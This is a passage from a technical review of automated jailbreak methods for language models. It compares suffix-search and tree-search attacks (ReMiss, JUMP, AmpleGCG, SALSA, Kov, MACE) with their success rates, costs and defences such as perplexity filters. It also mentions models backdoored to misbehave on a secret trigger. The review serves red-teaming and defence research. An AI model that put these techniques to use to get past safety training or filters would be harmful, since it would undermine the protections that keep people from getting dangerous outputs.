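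In practice ReMiss avoids most of this problem by multiplying the target model's log-probabilities by 50, or by 75 for the Llama models. With a factor of 50, the three scores become 89.6, −69.3 and −66.3, so "autumn" and "ladder" score nearly the same. The score then mostly compares the probability of the refusal with that of the target string. It still uses only one wording of the refusal, so a suffix might suppress that wording and make the model refuse in different words.

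### How well the reward gap works

The gap separated working suffixes from failures better than the loss did. On suffixes for Vicuna-13B, Xie and colleagues found that the gap ranked a random success ahead of a random failure 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the loss. Part of this advantage arises because suffixes were judged by a check for refusal phrases, and the gap directly includes the probability of a refusal.

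They also tested the gap on five models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% of prompts with the right one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harmful replies used in the calculation came from the same models with the trigger in place, so they were bound to be fairly probable when the trigger was present.

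A beam search produces suffixes and a second model learns to write them, as in AdvPrompter. But the published algorithm draws candidate tokens from the fixed reference model, so the proposals do not improve during training. The success rates below are for 104 AdvBench requests, with one suffix and with ten, and were measured by checking for refusal phrases.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | ReMiss |
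|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33 / 88 | 49 / 98 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20 / 68 | 48 / 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 96 | 89 / 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 / 8 | 5 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 / 28 | 17 / 40 |

ReMiss's lead is large on Vicuna-13B and on first tries against Mistral, but on Llama 2 the ten-try results differ by only three requests. Xie and colleagues credit the new score, but ReMiss also changed the source of the candidates, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the score's effect. When they reran AdvPrompter on the test requests, its ten-try rates were 74% on Vicuna-7B and 4% on Llama 2, both lower than the published rates. ReMiss's numbers come from a single training run per model.

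The role of the reference model is puzzling. Removing it from the score cut the ten-try success rate on Llama 2 from 11% to zero. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to the search pushing down the refusal's probability too aggressively. Yet the score multiplies the target model's terms by 75, so the reference terms should hardly affect the ranking. Replacing the reference with TinyLlama, an unrelated model about a seventh of the size, left the ten-try rate unchanged but cut the one-try rate from 5% to zero. These results rest on about 11 successful requests, too few to establish what the reference model contributes.

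Training took about 21 hours on two H100 GPUs for 7-billion-parameter targets and 31 hours for Vicuna-13B.

### JUMP: a set of suffixes shared by many requests

A universal suffix has to work on every request, which may force a compromise. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, instead look for a set $Q$ of suffixes such that each request has at least one good match:

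$$\min_{Q} \sum_{j} \min_{s \in Q} \mathcal{L}_j(s),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j(s)$ is the loss of suffix $s$ on request $j$. Suppose one suffix has losses of 1 and 5 on two requests, another has 5 and 1, and a third has 2.5 on both. The best single suffix is the third, with a total of 5. The first two together bring the total down to 2.

Their method, JUMP, extends BEAST to this problem. It maintains 50 suffixes and assigns each a random batch of 20 training requests. In every round it picks six suffixes at random, draws 50 possible next tokens for each from a separate language model, and computes the average loss of each extension over the suffix's 20 requests, which takes 6,000 scorings. It then keeps the best extension of each of the six. Because JUMP never ranks suffixes against one another, it is closer to 50 greedy searches than to one wide beam, and suffixes that share an early token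 can't displace all the others as they can in BEAST.

The algorithm doesn't directly minimise the formula above, because it optimises each suffix to do well on average over its own random batch of requests, without matching suffixes to individual requests. Matching happens only at test time, when the program computes the loss of all 50 suffixes on the new request and tries them in order, lowest first. JUMP thus avoids a new search but still needs the target model's probabilities.

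Hsu and colleagues tested it on the same 104 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the classifier Llama Guard judged at least one of ten tries a success, and the perplexity of the prompts.

| Target model | AdvPrompter, success | JUMP, success | AdvPrompter, perplexity | JUMP, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 96% | 30 | 514 |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 91% | 70 | 428 |
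| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 47% | 160 | 977 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 39% | 116 | 494 |
| Gemma-7B | 37% | 78% | 33 | 371 |

JUMP did much better on three of the five models, but its text was far less natural. Adding a step that favours low-perplexity candidates made the text more natural but reduced the success rate. At the strictest setting, perplexity fell to 107 on Llama 2 and 85 on Llama 3, while the success rates dropped to 15% and zero, respectively.

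JUMP++, which starts from handwritten jailbreak templates, solved much of this problem. It reached 50% on Llama 2 and 64% on Llama 3, with perplexities of about 120 and 80. Two competing methods also tended to do best when they started from these templates, so much of the gain came from the handwritten templates rather than the search.

Hsu and colleagues also ran BEAST with one universal suffix. On Llama 2, it worked on 43% of requests according to a refusal-phrase check but only 7% according to Llama Guard. JUMP's first tries scored 28% and 26% respectively, so the single suffix looks better than JUMP by the phrase check but worse by Llama Guard. On Llama 3, the universal BEAST suffix worked on 1% of requests by either measure.

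The time limit for an attack was 150,000 seconds, or nearly 42 hours, on one RTX A6000.

### AmpleGCG and diverse beam decoding

Liao and Sun trained a generator called AmpleGCG on the many working suffixes that a GCG run generates but does not select. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests, kept the 318 for which it had found working suffixes against both Llama 2 and Vicuna, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write a suffix for a given request.

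Here a beam search decodes the generator's output without using the target model. It looks for suffixes to which the generator assigns high probability, much as a translation program looks for probable translations. An ordinary beam search tends to return near-copies of one text, which is unhelpful when the aim is to try many different suffixes.

Diverse beam decoding, also called group beam search, divides the beam into groups and chooses tokens for one group at a time. At each position, a token's log-probability is reduced by a fixed penalty for every earlier group that chose it. Suppose the generator gives "river" a probability of 0.5, "lamp" 0.3 and "spoon" 0.2 at the first position, and the penalty is 1. The first group takes "river", whose score then falls from −0.69 to −1.69. The second group takes "lamp" at −1.20, which lowers its score to −2.20. The third group takes "spoon", which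 now has the highest score at −1.61. Liao and Sun use this penalty and give each group a single suffix. They report that the method explored different suffixes better than ordinary beam search or random sampling from the most probable tokens.

On 100 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG succeeded at least once on 83% of requests with 50 generated suffixes per request, 93% with 100, and 99% with 200. A reply counted as a success only if it passed both a refusal-phrase check and an automatic harm classifier. Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests on which GCG's single-request search had already failed, so it is unfair to compare these rates with that search's 16%, even though the 16% counts all its candidates. A more useful comparison is with 257 universal suffixes saved from one six-hour GCG run, which succeeded on 94% of requests, against 99% for 257 suffixes from AmpleGCG.

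AmpleGCG writes 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds. The GCG search that produced its training data took much longer. GCG needed 122 hours for the 100 test requests, so at the same speed the 445 training requests would take about 540 hours for Llama 2 alone, or more than three weeks on one A100.

The 99% also depends on the judge. It fell to 90% when *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) counted only attacks that a second, stricter classifier also marked as successful. Their improved generator reached 95% under the same rule. They trained it on about 5 million suffixes instead of 58,000 and used the stricter classifier to select them. They also found that generators pretrained on ordinary language had higher success rates than those trained from scratch (93% to 96% against 74% to 78%), even though the suffixes are gibberish.

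A generator's failure is weaker evidence of a model's robustness than a failed search. A generator trained on suffixes for an undefended model may never have learned the kind that would work against a defended one. Kumar and colleagues tried AmpleGCG-Plus on a version of Llama 2 with the circuit-breaker defence. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of all 520 in AdvBench. The search by Geisler and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on Llama 3 with the same defence, though the models and judges differed.

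### SALSA: suffixes written without seeing the request

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, leave out the request. They trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes from a public collection. Its encoder compresses each suffix into a list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the suffix from that list. Training keeps these numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so the decoder can turn random numbers into new suffixes. The training suffixes came from searches against versions of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, none of which was a test target.

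With 100 suffixes per request and a language model as the judge, SALSA succeeded on 96% of 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and on all 100 requests to Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. It also reached 100% on three newer open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. With only one suffix per request, its success rate on Llama 2 was 5%. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if tries were independent and each had a 5% chance of success on every request.

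| Suffixes tried | Measured | Expected from independent 5% tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are close, though measured success is somewhat lower at large numbers of attempts, as expected if some requests are harder than others. SALSA's high rates therefore come from many weak attempts. A service that blocked users after a few suspicious requests would stop most of those attempts.

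Rajput and Subramanyam argue that SALSA should work about as well as its training data if it imitates that data closely. They prove that the average success rates of the generated and training suffixes differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no suffix in common. The proof is correct but gives little practical assurance, because a generator that mostly writes new suffixes has a distance close to 1 from a fixed list of 1,686, so the bound allows almost any difference in success.

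An experiment on GPT-4o gives more direct evidence. SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests (95% confidence interval 36% to 55%), while 100 suffixes drawn at random from its training collection succeeded on 32% (24% to 42%). The generator may have added something, but the intervals overlap. AmpleGCG-Plus, a more elaborate method than reusing old suffixes, succeeded on only 22% in its stronger configuration.

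SALSA generates 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus. This 85-fold speed-up saves little time in a real test, because the target model still has to generate up to 100 replies and a judge has to evaluate them. The 0.04 seconds also excludes the GCG searches that produced the 1,686 training suffixes, and Rajput and Subramanyam don't report how long those searches took.

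## From August 2024: Monte Carlo tree search as an alternative

Beam search scores each partial suffix as if the user's message ended there, and it can't return to one it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) scores a partial suffix by sampling ways to continue it, and it can return to any earlier branch. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006 in work on the game of Go, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used it to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) used it to search for adversarial suffixes. A later method uses it to rewrite whole requests, which leaves far fewer options at each step. Nobody seems to have compared beam search and MCTS on suffixes with equal compute, although tests on translation and mathematics give some idea of what to expect.

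### How the tree grows

In the simplest version for suffixes, each node of the tree is a partial suffix and each branch adds one token. The root is the empty suffix. The program repeats four steps, which the review *Beyond Games* (2023) calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program picks one token after another using the formula below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
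2. **Expansion.** It adds a new node there.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates how good the new node is. The traditional way is a rollout, in which the program finishes the suffix with randomly drawn tokens and scores the result. Many newer programs use a trained model's estimate instead.
4. **Backpropagation, or backup.** It updates the average score and the visit count of every node on the path back to the root.

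The usual selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives it in this form, here with the symbols for suffixes:

$$U(s,v) = Q(s,v) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,v)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the partial suffix at the current node and $v$ is a possible next token. $Q(s,v)$ is the average score of all evaluations that went through $v$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the program has visited the node, and $N(s,v)$ is the number of times it chose $v$ there. The constant $C$, typically $\sqrt{2}$ for scores between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second term. The program picks the token with the highest $U$.

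The first term favours tokens that have led to good suffixes, and the second favours tokens the program has rarely tried. A bad first result can delay a token's branch but never rules it out, because $N(s)$ keeps growing while the program tries other tokens and $N(s,v)$ stays the same, so the token's bonus slowly rises until the program tries it again.

### The three-token tree again

In the earlier three-token tree, beam search with a width of two missed the best suffix, "ca", because "c" alone had the highest loss. This table shows the losses of the nine two-token suffixes as probabilities of the target string.

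| First token | Followed by a | Followed by b | Followed by c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

With one token of lookahead, "c" is the best start. The lookahead takes nine scorings, in addition to the three that beam search needs to rank the single tokens.

MCTS samples continuations instead of computing the full averages, so its early estimates can be badly wrong. With one random continuation for each first token, "c" looks best a third of the time and worst otherwise. Suppose the program has scored five suffixes and was unlucky with "c". With $C = \sqrt{2}$, UCT gives these values.

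| First token | Suffixes scored | Average, Q | Bonus | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | aa, ab | 0.16 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| b | bb, ba | 0.19 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| c | cb | 0.06 | 1.79 | 1.85 |

The program goes back to "c", which has the lowest average but only one visit. If it always tries a new continuation, it has an even chance of finding "ca" this time, the sixth time it scores a suffix. With a $C$ of 0.1, the three values would be 0.25, 0.28 and 0.19, and the program would return to "b" instead.

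The example shows how lookahead can find a good suffix in a branch that beam search drops, but it doesn't show that MCTS is more efficient. Beam search with a width of two takes nine scorings in this tree and ends with "ba". A program that skipped the single tokens and scored all nine two-token suffixes would find "ca" with the same number of scorings and without a tree search.

Lookahead takes a lot of compute at realistic search sizes. A standard BEAST run scores 8,775 partial suffixes once each. Scoring each one by ten random completions to the full 40 tokens would take 87,750 scorings, and the model would also have to generate about 1.7 million extra tokens. MCTS avoids some of this computation by giving most of its rollouts to promising branches.

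### Averages, maxima and the scale of the score

The result also depends on what the program averages. If it scores suffixes by negative loss instead of probability, the average losses for the three branches are 1.93, 1.90 and 2.03, and "c" comes last again, because taking logarithms shrinks the advantage of a single excellent suffix.

Ranking branches by their best score instead of their average would put "c" first on either scale. This makes sense for suffixes because the program chooses every token itself, so a branch is worth as much as the best suffix in it. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules using a value network, a model trained to predict the final quality of an unfinished translation. The maximum worked better where the network's predictions were good, and the average where they were poor. An average is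 less sensitive to one wrong estimate, so a suffix search should probably use the maximum when it measures the loss exactly, and the average when it relies on a judge's verdicts on randomly sampled replies.

Probabilities cause a different problem early in a search, when every suffix may give the target string a probability of one in a billion or less. The differences in $Q$ are then negligible compared with a bonus of around 1, so the search spreads its visits almost evenly. Leblond and colleagues dealt with badly scaled scores by rescaling $Q$ so that the lowest value seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

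### Too many tokens for one tree

UCT as written doesn't work with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An unvisited token has $N(s,v) = 0$, which makes its bonus infinite, so the program tries every token once before it tries any token twice. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out that trees with very many actions therefore stay shallow. With BEAST's 8,775 scorings, the program would try about a quarter of the possible first tokens and never reach the second position. Even the 256,000 scorings of a full GCG run would cover only the first tokens and, for seven of them, the tokens that could come next. The averages would also be unreliable because, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) explains, a search that rarely revisits an action can't estimate its value well.

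The standard remedy, progressive widening, limits the number of children to about

$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node has about 10 children after 100 visits and about 100 after 10,000. The program adds a token only when the visits justify it, and otherwise returns to the tokens it already has.

Something still has to decide which tokens to add, so tree search needs a proposal distribution just as beam search does. The target model's next-token probabilities are an obvious choice. Another selection formula, PUCT, uses such probabilities directly. Leblond and colleagues write it, apart from a temperature setting, as

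$$Q(s,v) + c\,P(v \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u N(s,u)}}{1 + N(s,v)},$$

where $P(v \mid s)$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$, the sum adds up the visits to all the tokens at that node, and $c$ is a constant like $C$. The bonus of an untried token is now finite and proportional to its probability, so the program can ignore thousands of implausible tokens. It will also ignore an implausible token that happens to work.

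### Kov: a tree of whole suffixes

At least two programs applied tree search to prompts before Kov. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) uses a form of UCT to choose which jailbreak template to modify next, and it reduces the reward for templates deep in the tree. *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses MCTS to improve instructions for ordinary tasks. Each node in its tree is a complete prompt, and each branch is a revision that a language model writes based on the mistakes the previous prompt caused.

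Moss similarly made each node a complete prompt, with a suffix that is always eight tokens long. Kov creates a new child by running one GCG step, with a penalty for improbable text added to the loss. Because GCG tries swaps at random, repeated steps from the same suffix can give different children. Using GCG steps solves the vocabulary problem, since the gradient and the batch have already discarded nearly all possible swaps. Progressive widening limits how many children each node gets.

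Unlike plain GCG, Kov's tree search can return to an earlier suffix and try another series of swaps, so it is less likely to get stuck. But only the best swap from each batch becomes a child, so Kov, like GCG, has trouble finding swaps that work only in pairs. Adding children also takes a lot of computation. With GCG's standard batch size, each one would take 512 forward passes and a gradient computation.

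Kov runs this white-box search inside an outer tree search, which looks for suffixes that work on a black-box model. One round of the outer search works as follows.

1. The program uses UCT to choose an existing suffix, or runs the inner search on an open model to make a new one.
2. It sends the request with a new suffix to the black-box model.
3. OpenAI's moderation system scores the reply for eleven kinds of harmful content, and the program averages the eleven scores.
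4. The open model supplies an estimate of how promising the new node is, which saves the black-box queries that a rollout would need.
5. The program updates the averages on the path back to the root.

Only the finished suffix matters, so Kov ends by returning the suffix with the highest moderation score found anywhere in the tree. A game program would instead return the best first move.

Because the reward averages eleven categories, a reply with the highest possible score in one category and zero in the others would get only 0.09. Moss chose the average both to steer the search towards harmful replies in general and because maximising the top category might make the search jump between different goals. But the moderation score measures how offensive or dangerous a text is, not whether it answers the request, so a rant might score higher than a useful answer.

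### What Kov's small test found

Moss tested Kov on five AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-7B as the open model and GPT-3.5 as the black-box model. The search used only 10 queries to GPT-3.5. Kov succeeded on all five requests and GCG on four, while three succeeded without a suffix.

These results are weak evidence about tree search. Kov beat GCG by one request, and GPT-3.5 complied with most of the requests anyway. Kov also used feedback from GPT-3.5, which GCG doesn't, so that feedback could explain the difference as easily as the tree. Moss ran the methods for comparable numbers of iterations, but they didn't necessarily use the same amount of computation, because one iteration of the outer tree can contain a whole inner search.

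There is slightly better evidence for the inner tree. On Vicuna-7B it reached a lower loss than the same search without a tree, and its suffixes were more probable as text, though still gibberish. Kov's final suffixes had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for GCG's. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 400,000 and 1.6 million, far above those of AutoDAN (Zhu)'s readable suffixes.

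None of the methods worked on GPT-4. Moss notes that OpenAI had updated the model since Zou and colleagues' successes in 2023 and suggests that newer models may resist token-level attacks better. The test can't settle this, because Moss optimised Kov's suffixes with feedback from GPT-3.5 and then tried them on GPT-4. It shows only that five short suffixes didn't transfer.

### A tree of rewritten requests

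The program avoids the problem of the large vocabulary by choosing among a few ways of rewriting the request instead of thousands of tokens. ACE-Safety, which appeared in November 2025, is a method of this kind. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027) presents a revised version called MACE.

Each move in MACE is one of eight broad kinds of rewriting, such as adding a role-playing scenario, making the wording vaguer or changing the format. An attacker language model rewrites the request, using the original and the history of earlier attempts. MACE sends the rewritten request to the target model in a new conversation. GPT-4 then scores the harmfulness of the reply and how well the rewrite preserves the original meaning, each from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

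The tree is up to eight rewrites deep, with eight kinds of rewrite available at each step, which allows $8^8$, or about 17 million, full-length sequences, compared with about $10^{36}$ possible eight-token suffixes. MACE evaluates at most 50 nodes per request, a tiny share of the 17 million, but it can try all eight moves at the root and still have most of the 50 evaluations left. The 17 million counts only sequences of rewrite types, and the attacker model can produce many different texts for the same sequence. The program therefore generates several texts at each node instead of relying on one that may be unusually good or bad.

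MACE selects moves with PUCT. The probability $P$ for each move combines the attacker model's confidence in its own rewrite with the chance that the target's first token doesn't begin a refusal. This resembles the suffix searches that give extra weight to the first target token, but here the first token only guides the search, and the judge evaluates the full reply. The program multiplies a reward by 0.96 for each level it moves back up the tree, so a success counts for less the more rewrites it took. A reward at depth eight reaches the first move at 75% of its value.

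Li and Song use the search to train two models against each other. The attacker learns from rewrites that worked, and the defender learns to answer them safely. Training gives more weight to attacks that rarely succeed or take many steps, which a plain list of successful prompts wouldn't reveal. For an attack with search success rate $q$ at depth $L$, the difficulty score is

$$d = 1 - \frac{q}{L}.$$

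An attack that works 50% of the time after one rewrite scores 0.5, and one that works 10% of the time after five rewrites scores 0.98. Li and Song acknowledge that the formula is crude. For example, an attack that always works scores 0.875 if it takes eight steps.

After four rounds of training, the average attack success rate over four small models and three attacks (GCG, PAIR and TAP) was 8.8%, compared with 65.1% for the untrained models and 11.9% for the best competing defence. These rates average the results of a refusal-phrase check and GPT-4o's verdicts, so they aren't pure measures of harm. The defender did worse against the attacker from its own training, which succeeded 17.5% of the time.

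Replacing the tree search with random rewriting raised the attack success rate against the trained defender by 20.7%. Giving all eight moves equal prior probability raised it by only 2.9%. The search therefore seems to matter much more than the prior. But random rewriting is a weak baseline, and Li and Song didn't try a beam search over the same eight moves.

### The nearest equal-cost comparisons

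Moss didn't run a beam search either. The closest comparison on jailbreaks is between two other methods that Li and Song tested. TAP uses a language model to grow a tree of rewritten requests and prunes the weak ones, somewhat like a beam search, while MPA uses MCTS. On Llama 3 8B, TAP succeeded on 15% of requests and MPA on 63%, with at most 50 attempts each. The gap is large, but the methods generate rewrites differently, and an attempt can involve a different number of model calls in each. Li and Song call for comparisons at equal computation.

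The best evidence about searching over tokens comes from Leblond and colleagues' work on translation. Their vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, and they gave each method the same number of model runs per token. Beam search and MCTS both used a value network to predict the final score, which measures how closely the translation matches the source sentence. A simpler method sampled complete translations and kept the one with the best actual score. The table shows the results for translation from English (higher is better).

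| Model runs per token | German: beam | German: MCTS | German: sampling | French: beam | French: MCTS | French: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.48 | 84.47 | 84.25 | 85.38 | 85.76 | 85.35 |
| 50 | 85.10 | 84.97 | 85.10 | 85.80 | 86.31 | 86.12 |
| 300 | 85.79 | 85.27 | 85.89 | 85.79 | 86.66 | 86.90 |

Beam search did better on German and MCTS did better on French, so neither is better in general. On French, beam search stopped improving after about 50 runs per token, while MCTS kept improving. French also had about nine times as much training data, which may have produced a better value network. With 300 runs per token, plain sampling beat both, though it had the advantage of using the actual score. Sampling would probably do worse on suffixes for a well-defended model, because a random continuation hardly ever gets past a refusal, whereas most sampled translations are at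 least decent.

Results on mathematics problems are mixed. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested a beam search that looks up to three steps ahead before choosing which partial solutions to keep. The researchers regard this as a special case of MCTS without its random exploration. Looking $k$ steps ahead multiplies the computation by $k+1$, and with equal computation, lookahead generally did worse than ordinary beam search. Stronger searches also exploited errors in the model that scored the solutions, and a suffix search can exploit flaws in its loss in the same way.

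Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) got the opposite result in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. They limited the number of tokens each method could generate per problem. The table gives the percentage of hard problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 33 | 54 | 60 |
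| Plain MCTS | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| Independent complete answers | 63 | 66 | 70 |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 66 | 70 | 71 |

Beam search's settings probably hurt its results. With a width of 5 and a branching factor of 10, it generates 50 continuations at every step, so a budget of 10,000 tokens limits each solution to about 200 tokens. Many solutions were probably unfinished when the budget ran out, which would also explain why beam search improved so much with a larger budget. A suffix search doesn't have this problem, because every partial suffix is usable.

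Plain MCTS did no better than sampling independent answers. It kept opening new branches near the root until the end, when too few tokens remained to finish them. The budget-guided version shrinks the exploration bonus as the token budget runs down and gives deeper nodes a small advantage. A suffix search limited to a fixed number of evaluations could make the same two changes.

MCTS did slightly better than beam search in two smaller comparisons. In *Planning of Heuristics* (2025), which searches for rules to solve a route-planning problem, MCTS tried 60 rules and ended 0.227% from the best known solution, while beam search tried 72 and ended 0.260% away. *DAWN-ICL* (2024) found MCTS better at choosing worked examples for a prompt. Both comparisons roughly matched the number of candidates, but total computation may have differed. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that comparisons of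 MCTS at equal budgets are scarce and that many of the paths it explores are used only to estimate values and never become part of an answer.

### When each method should win

Beam search should do better than MCTS when the loss of a partial suffix is a good guide to the loss it can reach once extended. This seems true of weakly defended models such as Vicuna-7B, where BEAST got most of its successes from roughly the first 15 tokens. Looking ahead would then mostly waste evaluations. Beam search also suits graphics cards, which can score its 225 candidates in large batches. In MCTS, each choice depends on the previous result, so running many evaluations at once means choosing some of them with outdated averages.

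MCTS has a better chance than beam search when good suffixes begin with tokens that look bad, but only if random sampling can find good continuations. Suppose "c" had 32,000 possible continuations, and one gave the target string a probability of 0.67 while the rest gave it 0.06. The branch average would be 0.06002, and 100 random tries would find the good continuation 0.3% of the time. If 1% of the continuations were good, 100 tries would find at least one 63% of the time. Nobody has measured which case is closer to real suffixes for well-defended models such as Llama 2, so it isn't clear that tree search would have fixed BEAST's low success rate there.

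Tree search is most clearly suited to rewriting whole requests, where there are only a few moves at each step and each evaluation is slow and noisy. Averaging over repeated visits reduces the noise. A beam search would rank candidates by a single noisy verdict and might permanently drop a good one.

A compromise is to keep the beam but look a few tokens ahead before dropping any candidates. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) describes a version that ranks each partial text by the best total score it could reach within a fixed number of further steps. For suffixes, checking every possible next token would take 32,000 scorings per candidate, so the program would have to sample continuations instead. With three per candidate, each step would take four times as many scorings. To keep the number of scorings the same, BEAST would have to reduce both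 its width and its branching factor from 15 to about 7.

A fair test would give BEAST and MCTS the same target model, proposal distribution and loss. Matching their computation takes care because, as *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) notes, width and depth determine the computation in beam search, while MCTS has a separate budget of rollouts. BEAST's 8,775 scorings would allow MCTS about 219 rollouts for each of 40 tokens, not counting the computation for tokens generated during the rollouts. The test should also include BEAST with restarts, with the same total number of scorings.

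## Defences from 2023 to 2026, and what they do to the search

Most of the searches described so far ran against models with no protection beyond their safety training. Developers can add defences that interfere with a search in different ways. A perplexity filter rejects some of the suffixes a search finds. SmoothLLM alters the prompt after the search has finished. Further training changes the model and therefore the loss the search minimises.

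### Filters that reject unlikely text

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues tested one on Vicuna-7B. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain AdvBench requests, so the filter accepts all of those requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | 1 minute | 1 minute, filter | 2 minutes | 2 minutes, filter |
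|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89 | 70 | 96 | 70 |
| PAIR | 46 | 40 | 56 | 46 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 20 | 14 | 32 | 20 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 10 | 6 | 24 | 18 |

A second minute of search raised BEAST's success rate by 7 points without the filter but did not raise it with the filter, probably because improbable tokens build up as the suffix grows.

PAIR lost 6 to 10 points even though a language model writes its prompts, so this threshold may reject some ordinary messages too. Sadasivan and colleagues don't report how many. AdvBench requests are all short English instructions, so they are a poor sample of what users write.

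A later comparison in *Snare* found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%, but made no difference to AutoDAN (Liu), whose prompts are readable, on any of three models. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that these filters easily detect prompts like GCG's but work less well against other attacks.

### A common limit on fluency and computation

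Researchers had been comparing gibberish attacks with readable ones, and slow attacks with fast ones, without a common standard. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, proposed one. A threat model defines precisely what an attacker may do. This one limits how unlikely the prompt may be and records the computation each attack uses.

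They measure likelihood by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If $C$ is the number of times something occurs, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

A pair that never occurs would have a probability of zero, so they add one to every pair's count. The perplexity of a window of $W$ tokens is then

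$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/(W-1)}.$$

For example, suppose "tea" follows "warm" once in 100 times and "kettle" follows "tea" once in 10,000 times. The perplexity of "warm tea kettle" is $\sqrt{100 \times 10{,}000} = 1{,}000$. Boreiko and colleagues check the perplexity of eight-token windows, so that a few strange tokens stand out even in a long readable prompt. Their lenient threshold of 38,276 accepts 99.9% of ordinary text.

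Because the counts don't depend on the target model, the limit is the same for every model. Checking a prompt takes only a table lookup, and the counts show which pairs made it unlikely. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a filter based on Llama-2-7B's own perplexity. Their strongest attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests under either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much compute with the model-based one. They argue that such a filter can make a model look robust only because testers run out of compute.

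The main test covered five attacks, ten models and 300 HarmBench requests. Every model received Llama 2's system message, which tells it to answer safely. Boreiko and colleagues ran each attack in its original form and in a version adjusted to stay within the limit. They also replaced BEAST's one-minute cut-off with a larger compute budget. The success rates below are averages over the ten models.

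| Attack | No limit | Original attack under the limit | Adjusted attack under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | near zero | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | near zero | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 22% | little change | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | little change | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | little change | 10% |

The limit reverses the ranking of the original attacks because it stops the two most successful ones. After the adjustments, the old ranking returns, so GCG can find working suffixes that are less strange than the ones it normally produces.

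PRS's large lead is harder to interpret. PRS changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the improvements, all inside a handwritten jailbreak template. The template may account for much of its success, so the result doesn't show that random search is better than beam search.

BEAST comes last, which is surprising given its results in 2024. On Vicuna-13B it succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with the 82% that Sadasivan and colleagues had reported. On Llama-3.2-3B it reached 14%, while Wolf and colleagues' rerun got 41% with greedy decoding. The limit can't explain these gaps, since BEAST did equally well without it. The safety-focused system message, the different requests and the stricter judge probably all contributed.

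A stricter threshold gives more protection: when Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that it accepted 95% of ordinary text, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But even the lenient threshold, which rejected only one of 300 requests in English, rejected 29% of the same requests in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. Boreiko and colleagues consider the filter's rejection rates low for most languages with simple word forms, but a service that rejected 29% of German requests would be of little use to German speakers.

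### SmoothLLM: answering altered copies

GCG and BEAST measure the loss for one exact sequence of tokens. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that makes the model answer slightly different versions of each incoming prompt instead.

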